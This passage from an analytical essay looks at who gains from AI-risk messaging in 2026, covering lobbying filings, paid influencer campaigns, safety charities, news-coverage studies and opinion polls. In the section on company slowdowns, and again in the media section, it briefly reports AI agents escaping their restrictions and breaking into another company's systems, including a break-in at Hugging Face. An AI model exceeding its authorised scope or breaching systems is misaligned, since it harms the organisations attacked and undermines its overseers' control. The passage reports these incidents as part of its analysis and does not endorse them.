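Other posts served a different part of the industry. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation by the watchdog group The Midas Project, found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles, most of them pro-industry. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended chip sales to China. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, adds that some posts criticised Anthropic. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, gains from sales to China,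 but that doesn't prove it paid for the posts. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement, and that post named Build American AI.

A single strategist would be unlikely to pay for both warnings about China and a defence of selling it chips, so the posts make more sense if several groups with different interests paid for them. A software company gains if Americans fear Chinese AI, but a chip company loses if that fear leads to export controls.

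### What lobbying filings leave out

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Each was a company record, and together they total $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia reports under a different definition of lobbying from the other two.

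Some other large technology companies spend more on lobbying. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than a third of the total for 11 large technology companies, Fortune (2026) reports. Even in their record quarter, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent far less on lobbying than either campaign network spent on the midterms.

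The lobbying filings list the subjects a company raised but not what it asked for. Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls, although Amodei wants to keep chips out of China and Nvidia gains from selling them there. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that filings also can't show whether the lobbying worked. To find out what a company wanted, we have to compare its filing with its public statements and assume it said the same thing in private.

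Companies also lobby on industrial policy, not just regulation. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that they want a government industrial policy that supports them. Someone who thinks AI will decide the balance of power between nations is more likely to support such a policy than someone who thinks of it as better office software. Companies can therefore gain when officials believe AI is dangerous in a rival's hands, even if they would lose if officials believed it was dangerous in the companies' own hands.

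### Charities, campaigners and critics

AI safety charities need donors to take the risk seriously. If donors came to think the danger was small, the charities would lose money and influence, and their staff might have to find other work. This incentive doesn't show that the risk is small, since cancer charities have the same incentive and cancer is dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, put $8 million into a campaign called Protect What's Human, according to Huxiu. Its advertisements ran in key states, and in one of them a mother described her child's suicide. A public relations firm recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to speak for the campaign. The mother's grief and the speakers' worries may be entirely real, but the charity chose to appeal to a present harm that viewers could easily imagine, although it is best known for its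 concern about a more distant one.

Some people in the field have interests on both sides. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that warns about the technology Anthropic sells. He also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so his wealth could grow if the company succeeds. It would be hard to predict from his finances alone which account of AI risk he would prefer.

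Huxiu also reports that in September 2026 the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said an agency had offered her a high fee to say that AI would destroy humanity. The script specified which papers to cite and how frightened she should look. She refused, and the agency did not tell her who was paying. If her account is accurate, some people who promote alarm about AI pay others to deliver their message, as Build American AI did, but one anonymous offer doesn't show how common this is.

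Training people to make an argument is different from paying them to recite it. MeteoWeb's *La nuova onda degli "AI Doomer"* (2026) describes an eight-week course in California, first reported by the Washington Post, that taught influencers how to talk about AI catastrophe. Some of them normally made videos about romance novels or climate change. Such a course is still selective, because it presumably spends more time on the case for worry than on the case against. But participants can reject what they hear, and those who later warn their followers may do so because the arguments convinced them.

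Donors can also shape the debate by paying for journalism. Transformer, which exposed Build American AI's mailing list, is part of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is funded in part by philanthropists worried about AI risk. These donors have an interest in stories that embarrass the industry. Transformer drew the estimates in this story from Google's and Meta's own advertising data, so readers don't have to trust its motives to believe the story.

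Academic critics who concentrate on present harms gain if funders and officials treat bias, surveillance and corporate power as the main problems, since those are the subjects they study. The charge that companies warn of extinction as marketing is also convenient for these critics, because it explains the warnings without anyone having to show that the arguments behind them are wrong. The evidence about academics is much weaker than the evidence about companies. Their fields compete for grants and attention, but a scholar who studies biased software may have chosen the subject because she already thought it important.

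### Governments as interested parties

Governments can use alarm about AI to justify new powers and reassurance to attract investment. They can also use warnings about a foreign rival to justify subsidies and secrecy. Sacks said that the United States should "do everything we can to help our companies win" and cut red tape. Innovation Council Action, a group he backs, planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

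But the American government has not always played down risk. The same administration stopped the launch of Fable, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents. Officials may sincerely want rapid growth and still dislike a particular product, or different agencies may want different things.

Beijing benefits if people see fear of Chinese AI as something American companies invented. In *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online used Wired's investigation of the influencer campaign to argue that the United States exaggerates a "China AI threat". The campaign Wired documented was real, but paid warnings about Chinese AI can still be accurate.

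### What Americans think the companies want

CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 American adults in May 2026 why AI companies and developers encourage people to use AI. Respondents answered yes or no for each of four purposes.

| Purpose | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 75% |
| Replace human workers | 78% | 83% | 71% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 79% |
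| Make tasks easier for people | 68% | 65% | 76% |

Many Americans think the companies are pursuing both power and science. Since 78% said yes to power and 71% said yes to science, at least 49% must have said yes to both. Most people in both parties suspected the companies of seeking power, and the parties differed less on that question than on the other selfish motive, replacing workers. Respondents also doubted that the government would protect them, with 67% saying its policies would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI.

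The poll asked why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it, so we can't use it to measure how many people believe the warnings are marketing. Someone who thinks companies want power could take a warning from them as a way to advertise how powerful their AI is, or as an admission that it is dangerous.

### The slowdown of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies went beyond warnings and took steps that could leave them worse off. Each step gives some evidence about their motives only if a self-interested company would have acted differently from a sincere one.

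Several companies endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees of AI companies. An endorsement is not binding and requires almost nothing of a company, so a company would endorse the letter whether it sincerely agreed with it or wanted to please its staff and the public for its own benefit.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to let outside evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

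A joint slowdown would hurt a leading company less than it seems, because its rivals would slow down too and it would stay ahead. A selfish leader might therefore propose one. But a sincere company might also call for a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone, if it expected less careful rivals to take its place. The call therefore doesn't help us tell whether a company is sincere. The evaluators are more informative, since they could see things the company would prefer to hide. Their value as evidence depends on whether they can publish what they find and whether the company can send them away.

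Coordination could also conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce because they could use the agreement to keep prices high. OpenAI's filing for July to September lists antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Both a cartel and companies that sincerely wanted to share safety findings would need such protection. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of collusion by protecting only exchanges about safety and requiring the companies to keep records of them.

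OpenAI's pauses cost it more than a letter or an essay would have, because it had to keep paying for its computers while customers could turn to its rivals. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training and other work on its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Both pauses followed incidents in which its agents had escaped their restrictions. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. These decisions applied only to OpenAI, which could reverse them.

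A purely self-interested company might have done the same. An airline that doesn't care about its passengers will still ground a plane with a faulty engine, because a crash would ruin the business. OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company's systems, and a product that did so again could bring lawsuits and stricter laws. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear human extinction, but better evidence that the company considered the faults serious. They also count against the idea that danger is mainly good advertising, since a company that believed this would have had less reason to withhold the model.

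In February, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to drop its limits on military use of its models. Amodei said the company had drawn its "red lines" to defend American values, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, so it would probably have given way if it cared only about short-term revenue. With a longer view, it might have held out to protect its reputation with customers and staff. The dispute was about how people use AI, not whether AI could escape control, so it is only indirect evidence about whether Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe are sincere.

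On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, supervision by company boards and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise. The audits will cost little compared with training a leading model.

The six signatories disagree about much else, including chip exports and open-weight models, so they probably did not all sign for the same reason. A company that feared regulation might have signed to persuade Congress that no law was needed, while one that wanted regulation might have signed because a weak agreement was better than none. Their motives would become clearer if Congress proposed making the audits compulsory, because companies that already intended to carry them out would lose little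 from such a law and gain much if it stopped their rivals from cheating.

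## How news organisations select and frame AI risk

Companies can announce dangers and campaigners can buy advertisements, but most people hear about AI risk only if an editor decides to publish a story about it. Journalists therefore have a lot of control over how experts' views are turned into messages to the public.

### What makes a claim news

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge listed qualities that make an event more likely to become news, including being unexpected, being negative, and involving famous people or powerful countries. Later lists added conflict.

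Suppose a research group reports on Monday that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled in four months. On Tuesday, a Nobel laureate tells an interviewer that AI may wipe out humanity, and another famous scientist calls this nonsense. An editor with room for only one of these stories will probably choose Tuesday's, because it has a threat, a celebrity and a quarrel. Monday's story has only a graph with wide error bars, although the graph contains more information about what AI can do.

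News judgement sometimes favours informative events. The break-in at Hugging Face made a good story because it was unexpected and alarming, and it was also evidence of what AI agents could do. Steady progress is harder to report because it doesn't become surprising on any particular day.

Editors also prefer announcements to results. Outlets rarely go back to check whether AI products worked as described, according to Marisa Porto, a journalism professor cited in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. Readers may therefore hear a company's promises without ever learning what the product turned out to do.

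### Who gets quoted

Reporters need someone to explain a new system, and the people who know most about it usually work for the company that built it. Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. It found that most articles were tied to industry concerns and that more sources came from industry than from any other group. The coverage also often repeated companies' claims about the value of their own technology.

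More recent figures from the United States are similar. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. People who worked for commercial technology companies made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned, while people from civil society organisations made up 3.5% of those mentioned. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and at least one, about a lawsuit between X and a group that researches online hate, was only loosely related to AI. The 67% may partly reflect how often executives are quoted in any business story.

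Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called people from the companies "AI experts" but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert". This is boundary work, and readers could easily conclude from the word "outside" that the real knowledge is inside the companies.

Even within the industry, most coverage goes to a few people. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), a study of 12,000 articles from 2025 by the media-monitoring company Carma, reports that Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, 13%. Dario Amodei received 4%, although his company, Anthropic, presents itself as the cautious one.

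Academic experts are just as unevenly represented. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, describe earlier research in which ten scholars took up 70% of the media space for AI experts in the United States and Britain over 30 years. They also describe a study of 3,098 articles from four outlets, more than 200 of which were written by one journalist, Cade Metz. Coverage can therefore change noticeably when a few scientists become more pessimistic or one reporter becomes interested in a new subject, even if the technology stays the same.

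### What readers click on

People often say that the media exaggerate danger because fear attracts readers. The best causal evidence on this comes from Upworthy, a website that became popular by promoting stories on social media. Its editors commonly drafted 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones at random to different visitors and counted the clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015. All the headlines in an experiment led to the same story, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the news.

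In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate (the share of people shown a headline who clicked on it) by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average rate of 1.39%, so if 100,000 people saw a headline, one more negative word would raise clicks from 1,390 to about 1,422. An editor would hardly notice the difference in a single story, but if a site always kept whichever headline got the most clicks, its headlines would gradually become more negative without anyone intending it.

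However, words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, although the researchers had predicted an increase. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. A headline about human extinction is more frightening than sad, so the best evidence that negative headlines attract clicks also gives some reason to doubt that headlines about AI doom attract them.

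The effect may also not apply to AI news for other reasons. Upworthy's stories covered subjects such as entertainment, parenting and women's rights, and none of the topics the researchers identified was technology, though negative words had the strongest effect in stories about government and the economy, which are probably the closest match to AI policy. Upworthy was also known for clickbait, and its headlines drew fewer clicks as the style became familiar. A newspaper funded by subscriptions gains less from a single click. Most importantly, the experiments compared headlines for the same story, whereas an editor who covers AI risk has to choose between different stories.

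Fear may still spread through sharing. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking is private while sharing is public, so people may share an alarming article partly to show others what they care about. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the pattern in its title and argues that it would give journalists a reason to produce more negative news. But much negative news isn't frightening, so neither study shows that warnings about AI are especially likely to be clicked or shared.

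### Which dangers reach print

The prominence of extinction in AI coverage is one test of whether editors just choose the most frightening stories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 that reported harms and to sort the harms into categories.

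Of these articles, 50.6% covered harm to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2%, and environmental harm in 1.9%. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI.

The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers kept only categories in which the model found at least 70% of the harms that human coders had identified, but the model also put many harms in the wrong category. Paywalls and missing pages kept most articles out of the sample, so it overrepresents free websites. The sample also ends well before the break-in, the resignation and the calls for a slowdown in 2026, all of which probably raised the share of stories about losing control of AI. Still, if the press had been writing mostly about extinction, errors of this size would be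 unlikely to hide it.

Outlets on the right covered existential risk somewhat more than outlets on the left (9.1% of articles on harms, compared with 6.8%). But in YouGov's September 2026 poll, Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious. This suggests that partisan differences in concern have some source other than the amount of extinction coverage. The comparison is loose, because the poll had no question about extinction and the articles were older and came from many countries.

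*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at politics. It covers the same period in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Of its 12,385 articles on harms, 7,893 came from American outlets, which the researchers grouped by political leaning using a fact-checking website's ratings. The table shows how many of the articles in the groups furthest to the left and right covered each kind of harm, and an article could cover several.

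| Harm | Left-leaning US outlets | Right-leaning US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones did, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that the government might misuse AI to promote left-wing views. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. People on the left and right who tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI could therefore have opposite biases in mind.

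There is a similar difference within the category for failures and limits of AI systems, which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. The category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and machines that wipe out humanity. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets mostly wrote about humanity being wiped out. The share of articles that covered extinction was therefore much lower than 20%.

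Coverage also differed by country. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The same AI models were available in much of the world, so a gap this large probably reflects local concerns more than what AI could do.

### Optimism and alarm

News coverage of AI was generally positive before ChatGPT. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) analysed New York Times coverage from 1986 to 2016. Crowd workers rated paragraphs that mentioned AI on how optimistic or pessimistic they were. Coverage grew sharply after 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs became more common towards the end of the period. Most of the other studies from before ChatGPT that Ryazanov and colleagues review also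 found a generally positive tone.

Their own study covers the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and used software to label what was happening in each sentence about AI, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one sign of danger rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it. Articles also mentioned AI more often after the release, which gave each one more chances to include such a sign, but danger made up a larger share of all the labels too.

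A bigger change appeared when two people read 400 sentences that contained the language of danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT's release and about two thirds of those from after it. Much of the increase came from practical threats such as fraud, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled.

The amount of coverage changed even more than its tone. The sites published an average of 132 articles a month about AI before ChatGPT and 842 afterwards. Articles with some sign of danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. If the tone had stayed the same, there would still have been about 317, so a regular reader would still have seen several times as many alarming stories about AI.

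Other coverage from the same years was calm or cheerful. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, found a cautious tone and more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. That could be because nobody challenged them, or because these were routine stories about new products, in which reporters quote nobody else.

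Coverage of AI in health became more positive after ChatGPT's release. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts about the use of language models in health, published from December 2022 to December 2024. When these sources mentioned risks at all, they mostly mentioned wrong information, and they rarely explained how the models generate answers.

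Press coverage can promote AI in some years, subjects and newspapers and spread doom about it in others. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that coverage tends to be led by industry sources and to take their claims at face value, but also notes many sensational stories about killer robots. Funding may add to this variety, since philanthropists worried about AI risk help pay for some specialist journalism.

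Coverage led by industry is not necessarily reassuring either. Altman and Musk, who together received 60% of the coverage of AI leaders in Carma's study, have both warned that AI could destroy humanity. A reporter who relies on such people can publish both extravagant hopes and extravagant fears. Both kinds of story describe AI as enormously powerful, so a reader who has seen no other kind has little reason to suspect that it might be less so.

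### What a frame does to readers

Content studies count what newspapers print, but testing whether it changes anyone's mind requires showing different people different versions. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) did this in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, using a nationally representative online survey. They varied the text and pictures about AI that people saw, then asked whether they supported developing, funding or banning it. The text's framing affected support, but pictures did so only in combination with the text. Replacing pictures of menacing robots without changing the articles might therefore have little effect on support for AI.

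The experiment measured opinions in the same survey, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted. On another subject, Lecheler and de Vreese could still detect a framing effect two weeks after people had read a political news story (*Getting Real: The Duration of Framing Effects*, 2011). But participants in such experiments usually see one frame, whereas newspaper readers see many. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel each other out.

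People who follow technology news probably get both kinds of frame. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who used more technology news were more likely to think of AI as social progress and also more likely to think of it as a Pandora's box. The survey can't show whether the news use or the ideas came first. But if news gives people more reasons for both hope and fear, as Zaller's account of opinion would suggest, a large increase in coverage could leave the balance of opinion almost unchanged. That would help explain why Pew's figure hardly moved after 2023.

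### Does coverage follow capability?

Over decades, coverage of AI has grown as AI has become more capable. The increase that Fast and Horvitz found after 2009 coincided with rapid progress in neural networks. Over shorter periods, coverage follows AI's abilities much less closely. In one study reviewed by Ryazanov and colleagues, coverage in leading American and British outlets declined after 2018, although language models improved a great deal in 2019 and 2020.

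The surge in coverage after ChatGPT's release, which also reached the Swiss press, is the clearest case of news organisations responding to a product. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model it had finished training in early 2022. Further training made that model better at conversation, but the biggest change in November was that anyone could use it. Coverage seems to have responded more to public access than to a sudden gain in ability.

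In 2025 the amount of news coverage was a poor guide to which company had the most capable AI. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the articles Carma examined and DeepSeek in 19%, ahead of Google's Gemini (11%) and Anthropic's Claude (4%). DeepSeek's models were not the best available, but they were newsworthy because they were cheap and few people had expected a Chinese company to come so close to the American leaders.

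Warnings also generate coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of language about warnings tripled after ChatGPT's release, growing more than that of any other sign of danger. The six months after the release also included the launch of GPT-4, the open letter calling for a pause and Hinton's departure from Google. Comparing coverage before and after the release can't separate the effects of these events, and the researchers don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change.

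Neither Ryazanov and colleagues nor Allaham and colleagues compared their article counts with a measure of AI capability. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI in general, and only 3.2% used news analysis.

A direct test would count stories about AI risk each day and compare the days after model releases, open letters and accidents. The most useful events would be those whose news value didn't match the change in what AI could do. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, around the time progress on Epoch AI's index was speeding up, but few people outside the field would have understood why it mattered. If stories about risk barely increased then but multiplied after an open letter that didn't coincide with a new model, coverage would be following what people say about AI more than what AI can do.

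The Hugging Face break-in would make an even better test, because the public learned in stages that there had been an attack, that OpenAI's agents were probably behind it, and that hundreds of them had worked together. The agents' abilities were the same throughout, so any difference in coverage between the first two stages would show how much editors cared that the attacker was an AI from a famous company. Any further increase after METR's report would show how much they valued the details.

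## How expert warnings and party cues move opinion

Researchers have two main ways to find out whether public warnings about AI change anyone's mind. They can compare opinion before and after a warning, or show a warning to some people and not to others.

### ChatGPT and the warnings arrived together

The Twitter study described earlier, *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, traced the association between AI and extinction to experts' public statements. The timing fits, since Musk and Hawking issued their best-known warnings in the last months of 2014. But the study measured what people posted, and someone who shares Hawking's warning may believe it, mock it or just find it interesting. No accident in those years suggested that AI could wipe out humanity, so the study is good evidence that people can start talking about extinction without a disaster, but not that experts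 influence opinion more than a disaster would.

YouGov has measured opinion more directly since 2016 by asking Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who included robots or AI was 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. It rose to 17% in a survey that YouGov (2023) published shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. No other cause gained in the 15 months between the last two surveys.

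The two surveys can't show whether the statement put AI on people's lists, because other events between them could also have done so. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, thousands of news stories followed, an open letter called for a pause, and Hinton left Google. These events were also connected, since Hinton said that progress in AI had changed his mind. A survey in February 2023, after ChatGPT but before the open letter, would have helped to separate the effect of the product from the effect of the warnings.

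YouGov polled Americans before and after the statement, which allows a partial check of its effect. The share concerned that AI would end the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in November. If the statement alarmed Americans, the effect had worn off or been cancelled out within six months. The open letter appeared before the April poll, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of warnings in general.

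The British rise may also mean less than it seems. Respondents were naming likely causes of extinction, so more of them could name AI without anyone thinking extinction more likely. About one in ten expected an extinction event in their lifetime, no more than the year before. When YouGov asked what came to mind first about AI, 17% mentioned its apocalyptic potential and 52% mentioned everyday matters such as jobs.

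Support for precautions was growing before ChatGPT and the extinction statement. The share of Britons who wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022, before either could have had an effect, and reached 64% in 2023.

### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Critics often argue that the extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on individual readers. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain.

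Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be consistent across topics. Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI.

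In the first experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers answering one point higher. The third experiment found almost the same difference, 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale, the difference was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of effects they had tested.

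That allowance matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the 69 effects existed, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Reading about extinction did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, stories about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms. In the second, readers thought the harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. This was the best evidence that the stories distract people from immediate harms, but it narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and in the larger third experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

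In all groups, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They also expected both to have about equally large effects if they happened, which is strange if they were imagining actual extinction. Perhaps the ratings were similar because most answers were near the top of the scale.

Hoes and Gilardi tested only readers, and institutions may respond differently. A foundation with a fixed budget can't spend the same million dollars on both extinction research and research on biased software, even if its staff worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. The critics could therefore be right about funders and officials even if they are wrong about the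 public.

The experiments also give a rough idea of how far people's beliefs respond to messages, which is one of the many steps between AI's capabilities and public concern. AI was equally capable for every group, so the headlines alone caused the differences.

### An evening at Harvard

Longer and more personal persuasion seems to have larger effects, at least on people who are new to the subject. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was both the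 speaker and one of the researchers measuring how persuasive he was.

About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after, choosing ranges of probability rather than exact numbers. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but when ranges are this wide, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by 20 points.

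Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject moved up and none moved down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. We would expect this from Zaller's account of opinion, because an hour of new reasons makes up a much larger share of what a newcomer knows than of what an expert knows. But the groups were small, and people rated their prior knowledge only after the event, so those who had just changed their minds may have rated it lower as a result.

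The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys with the same wording. There was no comparison group, some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, and the second survey came too soon to show whether any change lasted.

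AI did not become more capable while the audience was there. But the newcomers who changed their minds weren't necessarily being unreasonable, since they may have been hearing old arguments for the first time.

### What campaigners learned from testing their messages

People can believe a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which warnings would make Americans more likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

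Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners. Their paper aims to help build public demand for policies that reduce AI risks, including extinction, and it recommends talking about jobs and children to do so. This doesn't make the ranking wrong. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want their most alarming message to work worst. But their recommendation does mean that future warnings about jobs may come from people whose main worry is something else.

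The method also has limits unrelated to motives. Forced choices produce a ranking even if all 18 messages are persuasive, or none is. The test didn't include a group that saw no message, and it didn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion or contacted a politician. In the project's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat to their own work with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

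Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people turn away from messages about extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to relate the threat to. The message test can't show which of these explanations is right. Nuclear war also makes people think about death, yet the paper lists the 1983 film *The Day After* as an example of successful mobilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that viewers in 1983 could draw on pictures of Hiroshima and memories of bombed cities. If that is right, a lack of familiar examples weakens warnings about AI more than fear of death does.

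### Two parties and one technology

Democrats and Republicans can use the same AI models, so if worry came mainly from what AI can do, it should rise and fall together in both parties. Pew asked supporters of both parties the same question about daily life in the same surveys, which allows a fair comparison over time. The figures in the table come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

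| Survey | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| December 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| August 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| August 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| June 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

Concern rose by almost the same amount in both parties between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and moved in opposite directions afterwards. A simple calculation separates the shared movement from the partisan one:

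shared change = (ΔD + ΔR) / 2

partisan change = (ΔD − ΔR) / 2

Here ΔD and ΔR are the changes among Democrats and Republicans. From 2022 to 2023, ΔD was +15 points and ΔR was +14, so the shared change was 14.5 points and the partisan change was 0.5. From 2023 to 2026, ΔD was +10 and ΔR was −10, so the shared change was zero and the partisan change was 10 points in each direction.

The jump of 2023 therefore looks like a response to something both parties experienced, either the chatbots themselves or the attention they received. The later changes don't look like a shared response, because concern fell in one party and rose in the other. The best ECI score rose from 126 to 162.5 over those three years. Rising capability could still have worried both parties if some other shared influence calmed them equally, but it can't by itself explain why they diverged.

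Some of the change may come from people who switched parties and took their views on AI with them. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check this by following individual members. But switching would have to be common to produce a swing this large, and it wouldn't easily explain why concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

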